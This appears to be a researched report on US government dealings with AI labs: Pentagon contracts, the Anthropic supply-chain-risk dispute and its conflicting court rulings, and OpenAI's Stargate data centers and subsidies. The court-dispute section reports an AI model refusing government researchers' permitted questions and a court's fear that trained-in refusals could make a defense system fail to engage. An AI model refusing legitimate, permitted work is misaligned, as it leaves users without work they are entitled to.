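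So payments under the 2025 awards can't be why the labs rewrote their rules. The labs' pricing in other federal deals also suggests that they wanted something other than the money from the sales. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole federal government, announced that agencies could have ChatGPT's business version for $1 per agency (GSA, 2025). Six days later it announced that Anthropic would offer Claude to all three branches of government for $1, and in September xAI undercut them both at 42 cents per agency.

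Future revenue is the most obvious possible reason. Palantir's defense revenue was $15 million in 2011, and in 2025 the Army signed an agreement with it worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The Pentagon's budget for 2026 is about $1 trillion, and Congress has set aside a large sum for AI and offensive cyber operations. OpenAI expected more than one contract, because it announced its "OpenAI for Government" program on the day it won the first. A competitor would also find it hard to win over two million people who use a lab's model at work every week, whatever the initial price.

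Even a very successful government business might stay small beside a lab's commercial one. Palantir's entire defense revenue in 2025 equaled about 10 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue at the end of that year. A business of that size is well worth having, but it is a modest reward for a decision that could anger employees and put a company's product into a war.

The labs also gained more than revenue. They learned how the Pentagon planned to use AI and could try to influence those plans. Security approval to handle military data also reassures banks and hospitals. A lab that needs permits for power plants, licenses for chip exports and a sympathetic hearing on regulation may value the government's goodwill far more than its business. Conviction probably played a part too, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both described defense work as a contribution to national security. That claim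 is easier to believe from them than from Lockheed because the sums they receive are small.

Because the sums are small, the Pentagon cannot discipline a lab simply by withholding payment, as it might with a supplier that depends on military orders. To put real pressure on a lab, it would have to threaten the lab's business with other customers.

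## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company had until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to let the military use its Claude models for "all lawful uses." If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a legal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier's products from its own and its contractors' work. He would also stop Anthropic from working with the Pentagon's partners and every other federal agency. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California takes this account from Anthropic's head of policy, and the government did not dispute it.

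Hegseth said the Pentagon might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Anthropic essential to national security, and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the order, later counted this against the government because a company can hardly be both essential to national security and a likely saboteur.

### The two uses Anthropic would not allow

The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov since March 2025, on looser terms than Anthropic's commercial ones. The Claude Gov terms permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and kills people without a human decision. According to the court, these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts or switch the model off, so it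 relied on the Pentagon to comply. The Pentagon saw no security problem in this arrangement at the time. While the limits were in force, its counterintelligence agency cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting.

The dispute began in September 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, which summarizes a later court petition by Anthropic. The two sides were discussing whether to add Claude to GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon insisted on being able to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those two. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth made the demand general policy in an AI strategy memorandum, which ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every department contract for AI services.

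Amodei wanted an exception for autonomous warfare because he thought Claude could not yet carry it out reliably, given the harm a mistake would cause. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible what existing law "was not written to address." For example, an agency that lawfully buys phone-location records once needed analysts to work out where a single person had been, but a model could do the same for millions of people. Better models would weaken his argument about weapons and strengthen the one about surveillance.

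From December to early March, Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. The emails stayed polite, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The two sides were less patient in public. In January Amodei published a long essay calling for a "hard line" against abuses of AI within democracies, and the press quoted Hegseth saying he would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars." At the February meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. Two days later Amodei announced that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" accept the Pentagon's terms.

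### The orders of February 27

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company. Taken literally, this barred those firms from buying access to Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

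Agencies began to comply the same day, and within a week the Treasury, the State Department, Health and Human Services and others had started removing Claude. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to express doubts about staying. The company estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if they remained in force, far more than the $200 million ceiling of its 2025 award.

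Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon. In an internal memo that leaked to The Information, Amodei dismissed the protections OpenAI claimed to have won as "safety theater." He was not a neutral judge of a competitor's deal, but others criticized it too. In early March, OpenAI's Sam Altman conceded that the company had rushed the announcement and published new language for the agreement. The new language bars the intentional use of OpenAI's models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including tracking them with data bought from commercial sellers.

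Hegseth signed the formal designations on March 3, and Anthropic received them the next day. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, in his memorandum justifying the designation, he had called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat." Perhaps the Pentagon hoped the designation would push Anthropic into signing. Judge Lin thought it plausible that officials would have quietly made a deal after publicly punishing the company.

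### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts on March 9. The statutes define a supply-chain risk differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 27, 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2 to 1, September 25, 2026 |
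| Must the supplier mean harm? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted, in the court's view | Anthropic criticized it in public | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Failure to give notice beforehand | Violated the Fifth Amendment | Harmless error |

Congress passed the first statute in 2010 out of concern that foreign suppliers of computer equipment could leave the military open to attack. The statute covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Judge Lin found nothing in the government's record to suggest that Anthropic would do this. The government's whole explanation was in Michael's four-page memorandum, which warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations."

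Anthropic showed that it had no way to do so. Once the military has a copy of Claude, Anthropic cannot access it, and the copy does not change by itself. To change it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. The government offered no evidence against this. It eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, one whose workings outsiders cannot fully inspect. Its remaining objection was that it no longer trusted the company. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* also reports a finding that Anthropic could have "readily dispelled" the misunderstanding about its technology if the Pentagon had given it a chance to respond.

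The breadth of Hegseth's order also counted against him. The 2010 statute does not let the secretary exclude a company from other agencies or forbid contractors to deal with it on unrelated business. Anthropic lost one of its five claims, that Trump's directive violated the separation of powers. But Judge Lin made her March preliminary injunction permanent and refused the government even a short delay, as The National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) notes.

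She also held that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Her best evidence was Michael's memorandum, which listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. She relied too on the timing of the orders, which came the day after Amodei's public refusal. The timing seems weaker evidence than she allowed, because Hegseth had set the deadline two days before that refusal, and the date fits equally well with a government carrying out its threat on schedule. But the deadline doesn't explain why Michael cited Anthropic's conduct in the press in an assessment of technical risk.

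The second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, introduce unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to Anthropic's petition, the D.C. Circuit read "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control." On this reading, training a model counts as manipulating it, whatever the developer's motives. The court therefore did not need to find Judge Lin wrong about the 2010 law and, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq, distinguished her reasoning instead of rejecting it.

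The two rulings conflict over motive, though both courts had largely the same record, including Michael's memorandum. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, accepted that Anthropic's public statements were protected speech but found no connection between them and the exclusion. In his view, the Pentagon dropped Anthropic because the company refused a term the department considered essential.

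### The majority's evidence and the dissent

According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and it resolved doubts about the statute in the government's favor because national security was at stake. The court took a similar approach in April, when it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The United States was then at war with Iran, and the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with wartime procurement (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

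In one of the two main incidents the court cited, restrictions that Anthropic had trained into Claude stopped it from doing tasks for government users, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Steptoe describes these as refusals to answer researchers' questions at one agency, which appears to be the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Judge Lin had considered the same problem and given it little weight. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial Claude at the time, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the fault.

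The other incident was a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. In the California case, Michael traced his concern to a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software supplier. That case's record does not show whether the executive doubted the operation's legality or only Claude's ability to do the work. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

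From this evidence, the majority concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" running on Claude might "fail to engage." This could happen without Anthropic having any access to the system, because the company could train a restriction into a new version of Claude before delivery. Testing could easily miss a refusal that occurs once in many thousands of prompts. The danger is therefore real even if, as Judge Lin found, Anthropic cannot reach a deployed model.

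The same danger exists with every lab that trains its models to refuse some requests, and the government had conceded in California that Claude was no worse than the others. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had agreed to the Pentagon's term, but agreeing to it doesn't remove the refusals trained into a model.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the 2018 statute to address threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company openly building safety restrictions into its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or risk being labeled a national security threat. The words "any person" favor the majority, but the statute's list gives Henderson some support. "Otherwise manipulate" comes after sabotage, unwanted functions and data theft, and judges often read a general phrase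 at the end of a list in light of the items before it.

### The request for a rehearing and the duties of contractors

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same panel or before the full court. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that the company argued the majority had turned a law about "hostile foreign actors" into one that potentially covers every government contractor. Anthropic also objected to the ruling on procedure, in which the majority excused the Pentagon's failure to give advance notice because notice would not have changed Hegseth's mind. An official could say that of almost any decision he had already announced.

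Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, including Jake Sullivan and Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes them as saying that the decision came first, "with rationales supplied after the fact." They also warned that developers would avoid adding safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation. A lab might avoid that dilemma by selling the military a separate model with fewer restrictions, but this did not protect Anthropic, because the Pentagon objected to the two restrictions that remained in its separate model, Claude Gov.

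On November 18, the government opposed a rehearing, telling the court that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. He based this on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had sided with the executive. The petition still appeared to be pending in early December 2026.

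Until the court acts, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. Hegseth's wider order against all business with Anthropic remains blocked. According to the analysis on Mondaq, a contractor need not remove Claude or certify its removal until a Pentagon contracting officer tells it to in writing. Where a contract includes the exclusion, neither the contractor nor its subcontractors may supply Claude to the military, build it into what they deliver, or use it to do the work. Under such a contract, a shipbuilder could not use Claude to draft welding instructions for a destroyer. Its personnel office could probably still use Claude to write job advertisements, but the company should be ready to prove that it keeps the two kinds of work separate.

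Contractors must also make a reasonable inquiry before declaring a bid free of excluded products, and check the government's contractor database, the System for Award Management, for new orders. Steptoe reported that, as of October 19, the Pentagon had not yet posted a formal exclusion order there, which it must do to apply the exclusion broadly. The firm also thought the Pentagon might be exceeding its authority by suggesting that Claude was off limits on certain systems even when a contractor was not using it to perform a contract.

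### Moving the military off Claude

Replacing Claude took months because the military and its suppliers had built it into classified systems. The Pentagon kept using Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

By September 10, 2026, Michael estimated that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers. Maven had switched months earlier, and he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month, the department's deadline. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported his remarks from a defense industry conference. Michael also admitted that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, regardless of its dispute with Anthropic. On November 20 he told CNBC that the department did not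 use Claude for "war activities" or in its supply chain. This suggests the move was largely complete, though his wording did not rule out other uses.

Little independent evidence exists on how well the replacements work. Michael said that soldiers who used Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either, but his account is secondhand and he led the break with Anthropic. Vincent also spoke to two anonymous officials who had used GenAI.mil. One uses it for everything possible and refuses to look at staff work that hasn't gone through AI at least once. The other pays for Claude privately and said that 20 minutes of work at home takes four hours on government systems, but blamed the portal, which could not connect to an email inbox or support building agents. Neither official was describing the classified networks, where Claude had been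 in use.

The rest of the government never fully stopped working with Anthropic. In April the company briefed senior officials on Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software security flaws, and the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using it. The National Security Agency is part of the Defense Department, so its interest is especially hard to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic might sabotage its own products. Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling.

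On December 1, Anthropic opened a later version, Mythos 5.2, to vetted cybersecurity teams across the American public sector, through an Amazon cloud region reserved for government work. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that some organizations in an earlier trial found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. The organizations counted these themselves, and Anthropic did not say how serious the flaws were or how many had been fixed. Booz Allen, a large government contractor that took part, said one analyst used Mythos to review eight working systems in 12 days, work that used to take a bigger team several months.

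### Who should decide how the military uses a model?

Neither court settled this. In March, Judge Lin expressly set it aside as a question of public policy (*Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*). Everyone in the case, including Anthropic, agreed that the Pentagon could stop using Claude and find a supplier that accepted its terms.

The Pentagon argues that voters choose the president, who commands the military, and that nobody elected Amodei. Hegseth compared Anthropic's position to Boeing selling the military an aircraft and then choosing its targets. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made a similar argument in April, saying that operational control does not belong to "a tech company," MeriTalk reported. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a supplier who can withhold a critical technology or put conditions on it creates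 a risk even if it intends no sabotage. The institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit.

One episode in the negotiations lends some support to the Boeing comparison. Michael said in a court declaration that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, because it allowed exceptions to a ban. But for a commander under attack, having to call Anthropic is worse than having a fixed rule he can plan around. Michael also based his claim that Anthropic had wanted an "approval role" in operations on this offer. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond its usage policy.

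The comparison to Boeing otherwise fits poorly. Boeing cannot choose targets, but it can refuse to build a particular weapon, and it tells the Air Force how much weight an aircraft can safely carry. Anthropic's argument about autonomous weapons resembles that safety advice. Its objection to surveillance is more like a refusal to build the product, which a private company is ordinarily free to make. Amodei accepted that the military makes operational decisions and said his exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas," as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports.

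Michael has since described the disagreement more broadly, telling CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms prohibited "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. According to the California court's findings, Anthropic had offered long before then to drop all but two of its restrictions. So he was either describing older terms or reading the restriction on autonomous weapons very broadly. If a narrow clause can be read that way, the Pentagon has some reason to want no clause at all, because an officer using Claude to plan an air defense might not know whether the clause allowed it.

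How much a lab's refusal matters depends on whether the Pentagon can use other suppliers. Anthropic's refusal left a gap that took months to fill because the Pentagon depended on Claude for classified work. After seven other companies signed in May, one supplier's refusal mattered much less. If every capable lab refused the same use, private executives would in effect be making military policy, and the Pentagon's democratic argument would be strongest. In 2026, however, several labs were willing to sign.

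### What OpenAI's limits add to the law

OpenAI's stated bans on mass domestic surveillance and on directing autonomous weapons resemble what Anthropic had asked for, but existing law defines their limits. Anthropic wanted bans that would hold even where the law allowed the use, while OpenAI accepted all lawful purposes. OpenAI's surveillance clause applies consistently with laws such as the Fourth Amendment and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, and its weapons clause applies where law or Pentagon policy requires human control.

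If Pentagon policy permitted a drone to select and attack certain targets without a person approving each strike, Anthropic's exception would still forbid the military to run that drone on Claude, but OpenAI's clause, on its face, would not forbid using ChatGPT for it.

A limit of this kind can still be useful because it makes a breach of the law a breach of contract as well, so the supplier may be able to end the agreement without waiting for a court to rule on, say, a secret surveillance program. It can also preserve rules that the government later relaxes, if the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing. OpenAI says its contract does this. Such a reference matters most for autonomous weapons, because the main restrictions on them are in a Pentagon directive, and without it the contract's limit would weaken whenever the directive was relaxed.

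*Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed in the D.C. Circuit by two civil-liberties groups, the ACLU and CDT, came with a brief arguing that existing law is inadequate for surveillance with AI. If they are right, a promise to follow that law leaves the main problem in place. OpenAI's March revision partly closed one gap by mentioning data bought from commercial sellers. But it covers only "deliberate" tracking, which might not include a program that collects records on Americans while looking for foreigners.

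Anthropic had strict limits but no way to check whether the military obeyed them. OpenAI has engineers working inside the military, and Amodei's leaked memo refers to a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had supposedly agreed on. If that layer can stop a model from carrying out an order, it poses the same danger of failure in combat that the D.C. Circuit saw in Claude. The public cannot tell whether the layer can do this because the contract's section on oversight is blacked out.

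## What is Stargate, and what has the US government contributed to it?

In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centers in the United States. The sum is 2,500 times the ceiling of OpenAI's first Pentagon contract. Data centers of this size need permits, land and enormous amounts of electricity, so the government can help them a great deal without funding them.

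### The announcement at the White House

President Trump appeared at the White House on January 21, 2025, his first full day back in office, with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, and Larry Ellison of the software and cloud company Oracle. He called their plan "the largest AI infrastructure project in history," according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to invest $500B in US AI infrastructure* (2025).

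OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) describes Stargate as a new company that "intends to invest" $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion "immediately." The first equity was to come from SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology fund. SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations, and SoftBank's Masayoshi Son became chairman. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, agreed to build and operate the computing system with Oracle and OpenAI. Microsoft, which already rented computing to OpenAI, and the chip designer Arm were also technology partners.

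Work in Texas had begun before Trump took office, so he was endorsing an existing project. The partners still needed land and power for most of the other sites, and ten days after the announcement OpenAI asked developers for proposals. The $500 billion was a target, and "deploying" $100 billion could mean signing contracts as well as spending cash.

Trump's endorsement cost the government nothing. It may have helped the partners with lenders, utilities and state officials, though nobody can measure how much. OpenAI was the only frontier lab at the event, so the endorsement at least mildly favored it over its competitors.

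### One name, several owners

The sites that followed each involve more than one company. Oracle owns the chips at a campus in New Mexico and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. In Shackelford County, Texas, the developer Vantage Data Centers is building a campus named Stargate Frontier for OpenAI, and VoltaGrid supplies the power.

In August 2026, OpenAI signed its largest lease, for a campus in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, will build, own and operate it. OpenAI (2026) calls the site the PORTS-Pike Technology Campus rather than Stargate, though the tenant and the main financial backer are the same as in the January announcement. Stargate is now mostly a brand name for OpenAI's data centers, including some abroad.

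Under these arrangements, government help such as a permit, a lease on federal land or a tax credit usually goes to the landlord or the power company. OpenAI benefits only if its rent falls or its computers arrive sooner.

### Faster permits

A week before the White House event, President Biden signed an order titled *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). It told the Defense and Energy Departments each to look for at least three sites on federal land that companies could lease for frontier data centers. The companies had to pay for the infrastructure, including new power plants, and match their electricity demand with new clean power.

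Trump revoked Biden's order on July 23, 2025, and replaced it with *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). The new order keeps the use of federal land but drops the clean-power requirement. It covers AI data centers that draw more than 100 megawatts and the equipment they depend on. It lists gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal plants, but not wind or solar.

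Under Trump's order, agencies look for existing exemptions from environmental review and write new ones. The Environmental Protection Agency revises its air and water rules to speed up permits. The Army Corps of Engineers, which controls building in wetlands and streams, considers one nationwide permit for such projects. Wildlife agencies review ten years of common construction work at once instead of project by project.

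The order also reverses Biden's position on federal funding. It directs the Commerce Department to start a financial support initiative that "could include" loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy a project's output. An executive order cannot create a budget, so any such support depends on funds that Congress has provided. Under another clause, agencies presume that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not by itself require an environmental review. A $4 billion federal loan toward a $10 billion data center would therefore not normally trigger one.

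Other permits can still require an environmental review. In Ohio, SB Energy needs an individual permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, and the review for it includes a study of the northern long-eared bat. The company has asked the federal Permitting Council, which coordinates agencies on large projects, to help manage the application, according to its filing, *Portsmouth Data Center*.

Google or xAI can ask for the same treatment, so the order does not single out OpenAI, but the order's threshold is high enough to exclude small firms.

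### Federal land

The Energy Department began with a list of 16 possible sites, many of them left over from the nuclear weapons program. In July 2025 it chose four to develop first: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. A year later, the department's nuclear security agency had only just picked a company, Amentum, to begin negotiating a lease for a one-gigawatt data center at Savannah River (NNSA 2026). At Paducah, plans by the energy company NextEra and the investor Brookfield were still at an early stage.

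The site that OpenAI will use, the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant in Pike County, was not among the four, though Newsday reported that it was on the original list of 16. The plant enriched uranium during the Cold War. In March 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced that it was leasing land there to an affiliate of SB Energy, which promised in return to pay for a faster cleanup of the site. The campus also includes about 2,700 acres of adjacent private land.

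Federal land gives a developer a very large site with an industrial past and an owner that wants the project to succeed. The lease may also be a subsidy, depending on the rent, which the department's fact sheet does not give. The fact sheet also does not mention any competition for the land, whereas Amentum was chosen for Savannah River through a competitive request for proposals. If SB Energy faced no competitors, the Ohio lease would be better evidence than anything in the permitting order that the government is selecting particular firms.

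### A power plant paid for by Japan

The Ohio campus's computers will need about eight gigawatts of power, and cooling and other equipment will bring the total to about ten. A large nuclear reactor produces roughly one gigawatt. SB Energy plans to supply 9.2 gigawatts by burning natural gas, and Japan is providing $33.3 billion for the gas plants under its 2025 trade and investment agreement with Trump. Marshall and Camacho (2026), in *Details emerge about US-Japan deal’s massive gas, nuclear AI projects*, describe a Japanese commitment to invest $550 billion in the United States.

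The US government put no money of its own into the venture announced in January 2025. SB Energy said in its filing that it does not anticipate federal financing for the Ohio data center campus. Tim Walsh, an assistant energy secretary, said no public dollars are involved, according to WCPO's *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio*.

Walsh may be right about American taxpayers' money, but his statement leaves out what the government contributed. According to SB Energy's filing, the Commerce Department awarded the Japanese funding for the gas plants. Directing $33.3 billion to these plants helps one developer and its tenant, and competitors cannot get the same help simply by applying. The size of the benefit depends on the terms of the funding and on who will own the plants, and the Energy Department's fact sheet gives neither.

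### The tax credit OpenAI asked for

Federal tax law already helps anyone who builds a data center. The tax act of July 2025 lets any company deduct the full cost of servers and similar equipment in the year it starts using them, instead of over several years. This mostly brings forward a saving the company would have had anyway.

OpenAI asked for something more valuable in an October 27, 2025 letter from its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office. Lehane suggested that the administration work with Congress to extend a 35 percent tax credit for chip manufacturing to AI data centers, server makers and parts for the electric grid, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025). Latitude Media reported that Lehane also asked for federal help adding 100 gigawatts of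 power, including lighter regulation and money to train workers.

If all $500 billion of Stargate spending qualified, the credit would be worth $175 billion, but some of the spending would probably not qualify. Much of the credit would go first to owners such as Oracle and SB Energy, though SiliconANGLE (2025) expected OpenAI to be among the largest beneficiaries.

A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee objected that Congress had created the credit to bring chip supply chains back to the United States. This is a good objection to covering data centers. Chip factories need a subsidy because companies can often build them more cheaply in Asia, but AI companies were already building data centers in America as fast as they could get power, so the credit would partly pay for work they would have done anyway. OpenAI's case is better for transformers and the special steel inside them,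 whose makers would sell to data centers and utilities across the country. Altman used this argument when he repeated the request on November 7, saying that help for the whole supply chain would benefit everyone in the industry (Business Day, 2025).

### The "backstop" and who bears the risk

By then OpenAI was facing criticism over another kind of help, government guarantees. On November 5, 2025, at a Wall Street Journal conference, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that a government "backstop," or guarantee, could make it cheaper to finance the company's chips. Hours later she wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had made her point unclear. Altman said the next day that the company did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers, though it had discussed them for chip factories.

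An example shows why the word caused alarm. Suppose a bank lends $10 billion to build a data center, and the government guarantees the whole loan. If the project fails, the buildings and used chips would sell for $4 billion.

| Outcome | Bank, no guarantee | Bank, with guarantee | Government, with guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project pays | Gets back $10 billion | Gets back $10 billion | Pays nothing |
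| The project fails | Loses $6 billion | Gets back $10 billion | Pays $6 billion |

The bank can no longer lose, so it charges less interest. If the rate falls from 9 percent to 5, the owner saves $400 million a year. The government receives none of the profit if the project does well and bears the entire loss if it fails. If the chance of failure is one in ten, the government's expected loss is $600 million, even though it spends nothing when it signs. If it charges the owner a fee smaller than that, the difference is a subsidy.

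Guaranteeing many data centers would not reduce the risk much, because a fall in demand for AI would hurt every data center at once.

David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, responded to the episode by ruling out a federal bailout. He said the country had at least five major frontier labs, and that if one failed, others would take its place. A government would be unlikely to say this about a national champion, although officials find it easier to rule out a rescue before any firm needs one.

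OpenAI's landlord in Ohio, SB Energy, got a guarantee from Nvidia instead of the government. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) reports that Nvidia agreed to cover up to $105 billion in lease and power payments owed to SB Energy. Deutscher's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (2026) adds that if OpenAI drops the lease and no other tenant appears, Nvidia will reportedly make up SB Energy's losses, including any shortfall if SB Energy has to sell the site. Unlike the government in the example, Nvidia gains if the project succeeds, because the campus will use only its chips. Nvidia is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy.

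Critics call such deals circular, since the supplier helps to finance its own customer. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, replied that this one is not, because OpenAI will pay the rent. OpenAI says it will start paying only as finished capacity becomes available, using its revenue and money raised from investors. Huang's answer holds as long as OpenAI can pay, but Nvidia's guarantee is meant for the case in which it can't. A slump that left an eight-gigawatt campus without a tenant would probably also cause a collapse in Nvidia's chip sales, so Nvidia would face its largest bill under the guarantee just as its own income fell. The companies might well then ask for a federal rescue after all.

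### How much exists so far

OpenAI later described the January 2025 target as 10 gigawatts as well as $500 billion, or $50 billion per gigawatt. In September 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank named five more American sites and put the planned total at nearly 7 gigawatts and more than $400 billion. By then OpenAI was using part of its first campus, in Abilene, Texas.

| Site | Stage | Size |
|---|---|---|
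| Abilene, Texas | Partly running since 2025 | About 1.2 gigawatts planned |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Under construction, October 2026 | State permit for 2.6 gigawatts of gas engines |
| New Mexico | Under construction, September 2026 | Computing equal to about 5.1 million Nvidia H100 chips by late 2028, on Epoch AI's projection |
| Pike County, Ohio | Lease signed August 2026 | About 8 gigawatts of computers, with the first 0.8 in 2028 |

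Even if every building at Abilene were running, the campus would supply about 12 percent of the 10 gigawatts and account for roughly $60 billion of the spending. The four years end in January 2029, and nearly half of that time had passed by December 2026. Most of the $500 billion therefore almost certainly still consists of plans, contracts and construction sites. In July, 18 months after the announcement, ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026) relayed a similar judgment from a review by Data Center Knowledge, which said the organizers still had to prove they could turn the plan into working infrastructure.

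The New York Times estimated that the Ohio campus alone could cost as much as $500 billion, according to Nelson, in *OpenAI Signs 20-Year Lease at Nvidia-Backed Data Center Development in Pike County*. If OpenAI counted the campus as part of Stargate, the planned total would easily pass the original $500 billion target. But construction in Ohio runs through 2032, and only a tenth of the computers are scheduled before Stargate's four-year deadline, so the partners could plan to spend more than $500 billion and still not spend it in time.

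### Objections in Ohio and Texas

Many people who live near these projects oppose them. In a Bowling Green State University poll of 1,000 likely Ohio voters, 75 percent said they would oppose a data center in their community, WCPO reported. Nick Owens, a volunteer attorney for Conserve Ohio, wants to limit data centers to 25 megawatts. The Pike County campus would be about 320 times that size. He objects most to the gas plants' emissions.

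In response, OpenAI and SB Energy have made several promises. SB Energy will pay $4.2 billion for the new transmission lines and will pay for power under a special rate whether or not the campus uses it. This follows the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, under which the Trump administration asks data-center companies to cover their own energy costs. The cooling system recirculates its water, and Walsh compared the amount to that in an Olympic swimming pool. OpenAI and SB Energy have each offered $40 million in local grants, and OpenAI says it will publish the campus's water and energy use each year. OpenAI also hopes that a friendlier name will help, a plan Hale (2026) reported in November in *OpenAI wants to rebrand data centers as 'compute campuses'*.

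Paying for the wires protects households from the most direct cost, but they could still face higher gas prices if 9.2 gigawatts of new plants compete with them for fuel. SB Energy has promised to sell its spare power to the grid, which would push electricity prices down. Nobody yet knows which effect will be larger.

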